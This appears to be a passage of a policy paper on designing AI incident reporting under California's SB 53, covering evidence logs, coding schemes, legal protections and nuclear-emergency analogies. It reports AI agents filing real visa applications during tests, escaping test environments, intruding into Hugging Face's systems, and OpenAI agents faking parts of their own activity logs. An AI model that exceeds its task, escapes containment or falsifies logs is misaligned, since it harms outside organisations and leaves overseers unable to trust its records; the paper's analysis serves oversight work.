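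"Significant" also has no definition, and the guidance leaves a common severity score to future work. For now, it advises each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring, so two companies could score the same incident differently. Until a shared scale exists, like the one nuclear plants use, Cal OES would learn more by collecting the facts a score depends on, such as how many outside systems an agent entered, and scoring incidents itself.

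### Evidence to keep

A coded report is only as reliable as the records behind it. One of the guidance's ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Hoefer says this covers preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, analysing root causes and preparing an after-action report. Tamper resistance matters here because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

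For most incidents the useful evidence would be:

- the full transcript, including the agent's instructions and its use of tools;
- the exact version of the model and of the software that ran it;
- the settings of the test environment, including what the agent could reach;
- network records that the agent could not alter;
- alerts, and the times at which staff first read them.

Some of this information will be lost unless someone saves it. The guidance recommends single-use infrastructure for agents where possible, meaning computing environments that the company discards after use. This is sensible for security, but discarding an environment can also destroy the evidence of why an agent got out of it, so the developer should first copy the settings and logs somewhere else.

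GovAI's September brief proposes requirements for the data that developers must keep. Such a rule would need a minimum period, and two incidents from 2026 suggest how long it should be. In August, Anthropic found an intrusion from January, and in late September it found a visa application from May. A 90-day limit on transcripts would have erased the records of both, while a year would have been enough. The EU's Code requires developers to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that helps only if the raw logs still exist when someone discovers the incident. Keeping every transcript for five years would be expensive and could create privacy problems. A reasonable compromise would be to keep ordinary logs for a year and anything connected to a reported incident for five.

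Federal standards on this are still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published about two weeks after the guidance, lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for further work. It summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

### Public classification schemes

Researchers have classified AI incidents for years without any power to demand information. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers began building in 2020, consists largely of news reports. Its editors group reports of the same event and record who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed.

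The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria meant to let countries compare their records. The criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task. Only seven are mandatory, which is realistic because someone working from a newspaper article can seldom describe a model's training data.

In *AI Incidents* (2025), Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) propose a set of components specifically for mandatory reporting. They recommend collecting the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Of the schemes, this is the closest to what California needs, because a developer can supply technical data that a journalist cannot.

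The AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts risks by cause as well as by subject. The causal part has three fields: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. A related MIT project uses a language model to apply the repository's categories to events in the AI Incident Database. This makes it possible to classify over a thousand incidents with little effort, but the model can repeat the same error throughout the set.

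The visa applications show that coders could reasonably disagree even with a short list like MIT's. The repository treats an outcome as intentional if it was expected in the pursuit of a goal, but the field does not specify whose expectation counts. One coder might choose "intentional" because the model was apparently trying to submit a form and succeeded. Another might choose "unintentional" because Anthropic neither wanted nor expected a real application.

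A standard way to measure this problem is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two analysts each read 100 reports and each label 80 of them control incidents. They agree on 86 reports, which sounds good. But two people who applied that label at random to 80% of reports would agree on both "yes" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on both "no" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

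(0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.56 is mediocre. If Cal OES reported that control incidents had risen by 10% in a year, the increase might only reflect a change in how analysts read the definition.

Better instructions can fix only some of this. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in the database and two schemes for classifying them. They found that some kinds of incident are structurally ambiguous, and that uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. Cal OES would have better information than the database's editors, but it should still have two people code a sample of reports separately before it publishes any trends. If they keep disagreeing on a field, Cal OES should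 define it more clearly or remove it.

### Coding the visa applications

In the visa case, a model filed real applications after a practice form failed to load. The case is a good test for a reporting form because its facts are simple but hard to classify. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, all for nonimmigrant visas, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

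The first item on the SB 53 form allows only one date, but the applications came in two different months. Anthropic could not complete the second item truthfully, because the incident fell below the threshold. If Anthropic had chosen to report it anyway, the short statement could have read: "A model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. The department processed none of them." The answer on internal use would presumably be yes, if the model was large enough to count as a frontier model. An analyst reading the form would learn that something odd had happened, but not why it happened or how Anthropic found out.

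A fuller form could record the same event as follows.

| Field | Entry | Does it take AI knowledge to complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and number | One application in May 2026, 19 in August | No |
| Discovery and notice | Found in late September; State Department told on 8 October | No |
| Organisation affected | US State Department | No |
| Actual harm | None known; the department processed no applications | No |
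| Detection | Anthropic's review of test transcripts | No |
| System state | Model under test, with access to the live web | Some |
| Who directed the action | Nobody directed the model to the live site | Yes |
| Cause | Practice form failed to load; model substituted the real one | Yes |
| Safeguard failed | Nothing confined the model to the practice copy, and nobody noticed the filings at the time | Yes |
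| Potential harm | Low: officials might have spent time on false applications | Yes |

Several of these entries require judgment. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agents were "acting on their own". The agents did choose the website themselves, but Anthropic had given the model the task of filling in a visa form. The event still fits the federal definition of a control incident fairly well, because the task was at least implicitly limited to a practice copy, though it is doubtful that the word "significant" applies. The case is weaker still under the NSA's press release, because it is hard to identify a real-world impact from 20 applications that nobody processed.

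Coders could also disagree about the cause. One might enter "test environment fault" because the practice form did not load, another "model exceeded its task", and a third "unnecessary network access". All three contributed. PHMSA's form allows for more than one cause of failure, and an AI form should do the same, with one field for the event that triggered the incident and another for the conditions that let it continue. Otherwise a developer could report only the broken page and leave out what its model did next.

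The 20 applications should be covered by a single report that gives the number of submissions and the first and last dates. Counting each application as a separate incident would make August look unusually bad, while counting them as one without those details would hide that the failure happened again about three months after the first time. The false tip to the Philadelphia police should be a separate report because it involved a different model and a different cause, even though Anthropic disclosed both failures on the same day.

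Potential harm is the hardest field to complete consistently, because people can imagine almost any escape ending in disaster. The table therefore considers only what would have happened if the next safeguard had also failed. Here the next safeguard was the department's own handling of incomplete applications, so the likely result was some wasted work. The same model behaviour could have been much more serious on a website for requesting an ambulance. That possibility should be recorded with the cause, where an analyst looking for similar failures will find it, and should not raise the severity assigned to this event.

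### Why cause and severity need separate fields

SB 53's categories would be a poor set of codes because they combine causes with harm. If Cal OES published the number of incidents in the weights category, the figure would include only thefts that had hurt someone, so readers couldn't tell how often weights were stolen.

Separate fields for cause and harm allow more useful comparisons. Suppose Cal OES receives 30 reports in a year under a wider threshold. In 12 of them, an agent went to a live website because a test page was broken, and one of those caused harm. The other 18 had various causes, and five caused harm. Someone who read only the six harmful cases would see one broken test page and probably consider it unimportant. Sorting all 30 reports by cause shows that broken test pages were behind 40% of them, though only 8% of those did harm, compared with 28% of the rest. The state might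 then advise developers to fix their test pages, which is cheap, and assign its investigators to the other causes.

The two facts also become known at different times. A hospital may know within an hour that an agent disrupted its pharmacy, while the developer needs weeks to find out why. In other cases the cause is obvious but the damage takes months to appear. With separate fields, a developer can correct one without reopening the other. An emergency agency also needs separate fields because how urgently it responds depends on the harm and whether it is continuing, and it can send help to the hospital without knowing the cause.

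### What a duty officer can fill in

Emergency agencies have a duty officer on call at all hours to take reports. The officer can handle a chemical report without being a chemist, by looking up the four-digit number on the truck in the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which gives the material's dangers and how far away to keep people. AI models have no such number, and the officer could not tell from a model's name what the model might do next.

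The officer can still take down a good deal. The following questions need no knowledge of AI:

1. Who is calling, and for which company?
2. When did the event begin, and when did the company discover it?
3. Is it still happening, or could it start again?
4. Is anyone hurt or in danger?
5. Which organisations are affected, and has the company told them?
6. Has a hospital, utility or emergency service lost any function?
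7. Who can stop the system, and at what telephone number?

The officer records the caller's answers and does not have to judge them. The third answer can be wrong, because a company may believe it has stopped every copy of an agent when it has not. Callers should therefore be allowed to answer "not sure", which the officer should treat as "yes". The call about the visa applications would have taken a few minutes, and no immediate response would have been needed.

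The fields for cause, safeguards and potential harm should go in a second part, which the developer's engineers complete later and someone with AI expertise checks. The slides of NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange meant for learning and prevention. The officer's questions serve incident reporting, and the engineers' answers serve information sharing. Both parts should have the same reference number so that an analyst can compare the company's initial account with its later findings.

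## Confidentiality, legal protection and the incentive to report

The engineers' half of the form is also the half more likely to cause legal trouble. For example, an agent under test might get into a clinic's scheduling system and delete a day's appointments, and a patient who misses an urgent scan as a result might have a stroke. An engineer might then report that the team had switched off network monitoring for four hours to speed up the test, and that a colleague had warned against this in March. Other developers would learn more from that sentence than from the rest of the report, because they could check whether their own teams do the same. But the patient's lawyer would read it to a jury as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

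Prosecutors would also be interested in incident reports. On 3 December, the US Department of Justice promised in a memo to "investigate and prosecute" misconduct involving AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The department cited a September accord under which companies should keep rigorous internal controls and quickly find and fix problems. A company that reports an incident honestly could reveal that it did neither.

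Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for not following it. If the clinic's intruder came from a company whose framework promised continuous monitoring, the engineer's sentence could also be evidence of a violation.

### What SB 53 keeps confidential

The California Legislature exempted incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request documents from a state agency. Cal OES could therefore refuse to give a journalist the clinic report. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and did not mention encouraging companies to be candid.

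The exemption does not apply to lawsuits. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the patient's lawyer could ask the developer for its copy of the report. SB 53 would not prevent this or keep the report out of evidence. The act leaves "any rights or remedies under existing law" intact.

The need-to-know limit on access within Cal OES applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". That phrase appears in the passage about periodic summaries, but it could also cover an incident report linked to internal use. The act sets no similar limit for other incident reports.

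Before passing a report to another part of government, Cal OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but may still send it. Cities, counties, affected organisations and other developers are not among the permitted recipients, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could send the clinic the report about its own system. Cal OES could probably send the report to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer. A copy sent to the federal government would come under the Freedom of Information Act, which has different exemptions.

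The anonymised annual report must also leave out anything that would compromise those same interests.

SB 53 gives developers one modest protection for honest mistakes. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This should help a company whose early report turns out to be wrong, but not one that is worried about the embarrassment of an accurate report.

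### The federal cyber law limits how reports can be used

Congress anticipated this problem when it wrote CIRCIA, the law that will require reports of cyber incidents within 72 hours. A report to CISA under that law is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. Submitting it does not waive attorney-client privilege or trade-secret protection, and nobody can sue a company merely for submitting it.

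The law also bars federal and state courts from admitting a report as evidence or ordering a company to produce it in discovery. This protection extends to drafts and other documents the company created solely to prepare the report. Regulators at every level of government may not use information obtained solely from the report to take action against the company, unless the regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA.

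The word "sole" keeps this protection narrow. If CIRCIA's rules applied to the clinic case, the patient's lawyer could not obtain the report, but could still obtain the network logs and the colleague's March email and question the engineer under oath. The patient would lose only a convenient summary of the evidence, and the company could write a frank report without making its position in court much worse.

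A company has a legal reason to report before CISA asks, because it gets less protection if it stays silent. CISA can ask a silent company for information and then issue a subpoena. If the answers suggest grounds for prosecution or regulatory action, CISA may pass them to the US Attorney General or the relevant regulator.

CIRCIA lets federal agencies use reports to prosecute crimes arising from the incident, an exception to its protections that does not suit AI. In an ordinary cyberattack, the suspect is an outside hacker and the company that reports is the victim, so the exception poses little risk to the company. When a developer's own agent breaks into a clinic, the developer may be the suspect. An AI law that copied CIRCIA's text would still allow the prosecution that the developer's lawyers feared most.

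### Aviation uses a recipient that cannot punish

In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began receiving the reports instead. Through the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report unsafe events, including their own errors.

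The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then detach the strip and return it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and remove other identifying details before the report enters a public database. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* calls this structural de-identification, because NASA cannot later reveal a name it no longer has.

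The returned strip also carries a date stamp, so if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can use the strip to prove that they reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years.

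The system has received at least two million reports over five decades, or roughly 40,000 a year. Nobody knows how many it would have received without the relief from penalties. But the FAA gives up little by offering that relief, since it applies only to honest mistakes that did not cause an accident.

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents on similar lines. They would house it at NIST, which sets standards but does not punish companies. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Only companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their incidents would get early or fuller access to other companies' reports. This exchange is sensible, but it would appeal least to companies that expected to learn little from their rivals. The proposal's estimated cost was $10 million to $25 million a year.

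Like NASA, Cal OES receives reports but cannot impose penalties. The important difference is that Cal OES may forward a report, with the company's name, to the Attorney General. The Legislature could prohibit this except in specified cases, such as when a report was knowingly false.

The aviation model would still protect people who report only a few of the incidents that SB 53 now covers, because it excludes accidents and three of SB 53's four categories require someone to have been harmed. It would fit better with the near misses that California might add. It also protects individuals rather than companies. An engineer who switched off monitoring may be more afraid of being fired than of being penalized by a state agency, and a waiver from Cal OES wouldn't prevent the firing.

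### Chemical law gives the public a right to know

EPCRA, the law under which Cal OES already takes telephone reports of chemical releases, starts from the opposite principle, that the public has a right to know about chemical hazards. Congress passed it in 1986, less than two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who had not known what the plant stored.

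After its emergency call, a company must send a written follow-up notice that covers the response to the release, any known health risks and, where appropriate, medical advice for people exposed. Anyone may read the notice through the local emergency planning committee. If the company fails to send one, any resident may sue to make it comply.

On routine inventory forms, companies may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical as a trade secret, and they must still name its general class. They must show EPA that they have kept the identity secret, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily work it out from the product. In a medical emergency, a doctor or nurse can obtain the identity immediately. The trade-secret provision does not cover notices of emergency releases.

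This openness works partly because people living near a chemical plant can ask for better alarms or plan an escape route. The people an AI agent will affect cannot be identified in advance, since nobody could have guessed that it would enter this clinic. After an incident, though, the affected people are known, and they have much the same claim to information as a plant's neighbours. Technical details, such as how an agent got past a barrier, are riskier to publish than the name of a leaked chemical because they might help someone repeat the incident.

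Even chemical law protects those who report. Under CERCLA, the companion act on hazardous substances, prosecutors may not use a required notification in a criminal case against the person who made it, except for perjury or a false statement. Congress therefore let the public read about a spill while limiting how prosecutors could use the notification. For AI, California keeps reports secret from the public but gives those who file them almost no protection in court.

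| | SB 53 | CIRCIA | Aviation system | Chemical-release law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | CISA | NASA | National, state and local authorities |
| Can the public read reports? | No, only an anonymised annual summary | No, only anonymised information | Yes, without names | Yes, follow-up notices |
| Can a plaintiff use the report? | The act does not prevent it | No, but the underlying records remain available | Hard to do, since nothing in the database names the reporter | Yes |
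| Can the authorities use it to punish? | Yes | Regulators mostly cannot; prosecutors sometimes can | No, except for accidents and crimes | Yes, but criminal use of the initial notification is limited |

### How fear of lawsuits changes the record

Limits on use are needed only if companies do not write frank accounts without them. The best evidence that they do not comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks.

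In American law, attorney-client privilege and work-product immunity can both protect material from discovery. The privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to a consultant who helps the lawyer give it. The immunity covers documents prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. After a cybersecurity breach, companies often have an outside lawyer hire the forensic investigators so that these protections might cover the findings. One large cybersecurity firm reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

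Courts have become less willing to accept this arrangement. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports that four rulings from 2020 to 2023 narrowed the protection for forensic reports, and relays two lawyers' advice to assume that communications with a forensic firm will not be privileged. Many companies responded by having less written down. All 23 breach lawyers in the interview study sometimes avoided asking for a final written report, and about half did so as standard practice. One lawyer commissioned reports in about 75% of cases before the 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers now requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

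When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". The same lawyer did not want a report to list nine recommended repairs, because the client might make only three and one of the other six would have prevented the next attack. This advice removed the recommendations, which are the most useful part of a report for prevention and the part an agency such as Cal OES would most want to read.

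The lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the client had been breached despite strong security, and less willing when the investigation found serious negligence. Anyone who studied only these reports would conclude that breaches mostly happen to careful companies. A collection of AI incident reports could have the same bias, and Cal OES could not detect it from the reports alone.

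Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They took notes instead of recording, because early conversations suggested that recording would deter participants, and then sent their findings to participants for correction. Their sample was also weighted towards firms that insurers or rankings had singled out. Still, lawyers had little reason to invent a practice that reflects badly on their profession, and the investigators described it too.

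They propose making materials from an incident investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, so companies would no longer need to organise the investigation around privilege. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. This disclosure requirement is essential for AI, because confidentiality alone would make it safer to write a frank report but would not give anyone outside the company a reason to expect one.

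The amounts at stake help explain the caution. California's privacy law lets people claim $100 to $750 each from a company that exposed their data, and Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* suggests that this may be why breach lawsuits have increased since 2020. At those rates, exposing the data of 10,000 Californians could cost $1 million to $7.5 million. The lower figure equals the maximum penalty under SB 53 for failing to report an incident. This comparison applies only to AI incidents that expose personal data, and most of the agent escapes of 2026 did not. But when the first report is due, a company's lawyers may not know whether personal data was exposed.

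### Does reporting raise or lower legal risk?

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that AI incident reporting could invite litigation. If so, he expected any such proposal to face stiff opposition. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argued that reporting instead helps companies defend themselves against negligence claims. An accused company has to show that it acted reasonably, she said, and one that took part in a reporting system, learned from others' incidents and made improvements has documents to prove it.

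Both can be right about different companies. Jeanmarie's argument works for a developer that reports a disabled monitor in March and fixes the problem by April. If the developer does nothing and its agent enters the clinic in July, the March report becomes the strongest evidence against it. This is what the lawyer feared about the list of nine repairs. A reporting system without legal protection may attract companies that are confident of fixing their problems and deter those that most need help, though nobody has measured this for AI.

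GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. Given the lack of evidence, a pilot is reasonable if it measures whether the same companies report earlier and more completely than they did before, using affected organisations' logs as a check. A rise in the number of reports would not be enough to show success, since companies could fill a protected channel with trivial ones.

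The federal government has tried both pressure and leniency. In October the White House task force on AI presented disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). In mid-November it urged federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on the news page of Emergent, a software vendor.

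Such advice would only partly reassure a company's lawyers, because it would not bind California's Attorney General or prevent a patient from suing. The Justice Department's memo followed about three weeks later, so a careful lawyer would probably conclude that regulators might be lenient but prosecutors had promised nothing. A California safe harbour, in turn, could restrict the state's own agencies and courts but not federal prosecutors.

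There is also a serious argument against making legal protection too broad. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for developers' other duties. If reporting protected developers from all claims, they could injure people and avoid liability by filing a form. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which summarises a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, pairs safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. It limits the protection to liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system. CIRCIA similarly protects the report but leaves the company answerable for what it did.

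### Five companies cannot hide among themselves

Removing names from reports seems simpler than changing the rules of evidence, and it works in aviation because there are so many pilots. It may not hide which frontier AI company a report came from, because there are so few of them. In June the Institute for Security and Technology put the number at roughly five.

Suppose Cal OES publishes an incident from one of five companies without naming the company. Someone with no other information has a one-in-five chance of guessing which company it was. Each rival company has a one-in-four chance, because it knows the incident was not its own.

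Now suppose the published account includes two vague facts, for example that the agent was testing office software and that it entered a medical organisation. Suppose also that each fact would fit any given innocent company 40% of the time, and that the two are independent. The chance that an innocent company fits both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The chance that none of the other four fits is

(1 − 0.16)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.50

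so half the time only the real company remains. A third equally vague fact lowers the chance of a false match to 0.064, and the chance that only one company remains rises to (1 − 0.064)<sup>4</sup>, or about 77%. Among 500,000 pilots, the same three facts would still leave about 32,000 candidates.

Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve this. If the state reports seven incidents and companies have announced six, a reporter can ask each of the five AI companies about the seventh. Statistical agencies often withhold any figure based on fewer than three companies. Under that rule, if each of the five companies had only one kind of incident, Cal OES could not publish separate figures for two kinds, because that would require at least six companies.

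Combining California's reports with those that New York and Illinois will collect would do little to keep companies anonymous, because the same few companies would be reporting in all three states. Including smaller developers and the businesses that use AI models would help more. Until then, Cal OES should tell companies plainly that readers may identify them, because companies would report less candidly if a promise of anonymity failed even once. The law should protect them by limiting what people can do with a report.

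### Why companies stay silent, and who else can speak

The United States has no broad rule requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Many companies that say nothing are therefore breaking no law. Disclosure is also unfair to the company that goes first, which appears in the news while a rival with worse failures and poorer monitoring may look safe. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible.

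Penalties change this calculation only if someone is likely to discover that the company failed to report. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the Attorney General will learn of an unreported incident, the maximum SB 53 penalty has an expected cost of $100,000. That is less than a company with more than $500 million in revenue might pay its lawyers to handle one lawsuit. Raising the maximum would help somewhat, but making discovery ten times more likely would raise the expected cost as much as a tenfold increase in the fine, and discovery also gives the state information about the incident. Three groups outside management can make discovery more likely.

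Employees are the best placed to know about problems inside an AI developer. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a disclosure through it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter.

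The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A salesperson who overheard engineers discussing the clinic would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the general law protects reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law, and that it excludes contractors, whom AI companies often use to test their models for weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that SB 53 provides no compensatory or punitive damages, which may make a long lawsuit hard to justify.

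The act also protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General or federal authorities, but its list of outside bodies leaves out Cal OES. An employee who tells Cal OES that the company illegally failed to report an incident could rely on the general law. But if the incident was below the threshold, as officials said of the attack on Hugging Face, the company had no duty to report it, so there was no violation to disclose. An employee reporting that attack would have to argue that it revealed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Adding Cal OES to the list and covering contractors would be simple fixes.

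Victims can report what a developer does not know or will not admit. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, a blog essay by harmoniousdiscourse, the intruding agent spent several days in July mapping Hugging Face's systems before the security team shut it out. If Cal OES had received a notice from Hugging Face, it could have asked each of the five or so frontier developers whether the agent was theirs. Asking them all would take an afternoon, so the small number of developers, which prevents anonymity, also makes an incident easier to trace.

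Reports from the public, which Cal OES is not required to review, will be less reliable, but they may matter most for models that no frontier developer controls. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, no developer would be watching its logs. The first people to notice would probably be those whose computers it had infected, and an agency that ignored their reports would miss the incident. Matias and Zhang also note that after OpenAI's breach became public, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own. One outside report can therefore prompt several companies to search their records.

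### A tiered scheme

These models suggest giving different readers different parts of a report, with legal protection only for the part that needs it.

| Reader | What they receive | Legal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | The answers to the seven basic questions, including who is affected and who can stop the system | May pass them at once to victims, police, hospitals and utilities |
| Cleared analysts | The engineers' full account, with transcripts and logs | Nobody may use the account or its drafts in court or to impose a penalty; the underlying records stay available |
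| Other developers | The cause, the safeguard that failed and the repair, without the company's name | For safety work only, with penalties for passing it on |
| The public | Periodic figures, and a short notice naming the developer when its system has harmed someone outside the company | Open to anyone, after the affected organisation has had time to fix any weakness |

In the clinic case, the duty officer could give the clinic the developer's phone number within a day. The analysts would read about the disabled monitor and the March warning. Other developers would learn that somebody had switched off monitoring to save time and that an agent had escaped while it was off. The public would learn that a named company's agent had deleted a clinic's appointments. The patient could still sue, using the logs and the email as evidence.

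The protection for the second tier should depend on the company's conduct, as it does in aviation and under CIRCIA. A developer would lose it by reporting late, knowingly leaving out an important fact, or waiting until someone else had exposed the incident. Cal OES could tell the Attorney General that a company had lost its protection without first handing over the engineers' account, and a court could settle any dispute. Prosecutors would need an exception for deliberate crimes, but it should be narrower than CIRCIA's so that it doesn't cover every intrusion by a developer's own agent.

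Developers have some experience with the third tier because they already have an agreement to exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of that agreement unclear. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that treating information sharing and incident reporting as the same thing can produce mechanisms too broad to act on. Under the tiered scheme, Cal OES would write up the lesson for other developers instead of forwarding them the report.

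The third tier is nevertheless the weakest. Its readers are the company's competitors, who have the most to gain from knowing which company failed and the best chance of identifying it. Removing the details that identify the company would often remove those that make the lesson useful, such as the type of test or the way the agent escaped. If a competitor told a journalist, Cal OES would have trouble proving which of the four had done it. The agency could hide each company better by waiting until it had several similar incidents and describing them together, but other developers might run tests with their monitoring switched off during the months it waited.

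## How emergency agencies have handled technical reports they could not judge

Analysts in such a scheme would have to understand an engineer's account of a failed safeguard, and Cal OES may have few people who can. Emergency managers have faced the same difficulty with reactors, fertiliser, radiation forecasts, earthquake swarms and ransomware. In each of the five cases below, officials had to act on information they could not check themselves.

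### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a loss of cooling melted part of a reactor core at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant notified the state's emergency management agency about three hours after the accident began. The agency knew how to evacuate a county, but its staff could not tell from reactor data whether to do so. They relied on the state's radiation bureau and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, for that judgment.

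Two days later these experts gave opposite advice. On the morning of 30 March, a helicopter crew measured radiation of 1,200 millirem an hour directly above one of the plant's vents. Officials at NRC headquarters thought the reading had been taken outside the plant's boundary, and one of them telephoned the emergency agency to recommend an evacuation. The state's radiation experts thought one was unnecessary.

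The NRC's advice would have been reasonable if the crew had taken the reading where its officials thought. Federal guidance put the lowest dose that could justify evacuation at 1,000 millirem, and a person exposed to 1,200 millirem an hour would receive that dose in 50 minutes. The emergency agency had the reading but did not know where the crew had taken it, so it could not settle the disagreement.

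Governor Dick Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman and then told people within ten miles to stay indoors. Around midday he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. By a later estimate, about 144,000 people left, far more than his advice covered.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that emergency plans state clearly and consistently what officials and power companies should do if radiation escaped. It also wanted the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to approve a state's plan before any new plant in that state received an operating licence.

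### The four emergency levels

After the accident, the NRC adopted 16 standards for emergency planning. One requires the plant to classify its own condition at one of four levels. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* explains that the levels group events by their possible consequences and the response they require. The table combines the NRC's definitions with the advice to residents in *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*, published by Louisiana's emergency agency, GOHSEP. The "guideline" is the radiation dose at which federal guidance recommends protecting the public.

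| Level | Condition of the plant | What state and local agencies do | What the public does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining, with no release that needs an outside response | Stand by | Nothing |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially or may do so; any release should be a small fraction of the guideline | Get emergency centres ready | Nothing |
| Site area emergency | Major safety systems have failed or may fail; any release should stay below the guideline outside the site | Staff the centres and prepare to warn people | Listen for instructions |
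| General emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, and a release could exceed the guideline outside the site | Tell people to shelter or leave | Follow the instructions |

An early NRC table listed the plant's duties beside those of the authorities. For an unusual event, the plant informs the state as soon as it discovers it, and then either closes the matter with a spoken summary or raises the emergency level. The state stands by and sends firefighters or police if the plant asks for them. Under current rules, the plant has 15 minutes to choose a level once its instruments show the condition, and another 15 to notify the state and local authorities.

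For example, the emergency level rises as a plant loses sources of the electricity it needs to cool its reactor. A plant that is down to its last source of power declares an alert. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, losing that source too makes the event a site area emergency, and a prolonged loss of all power makes it a general emergency. The most serious condition always sets the level, so four conditions at the lowest level and one at the third make a site area emergency. EPA similarly starts from the lowest of a chemical's tentative reportable quantities.

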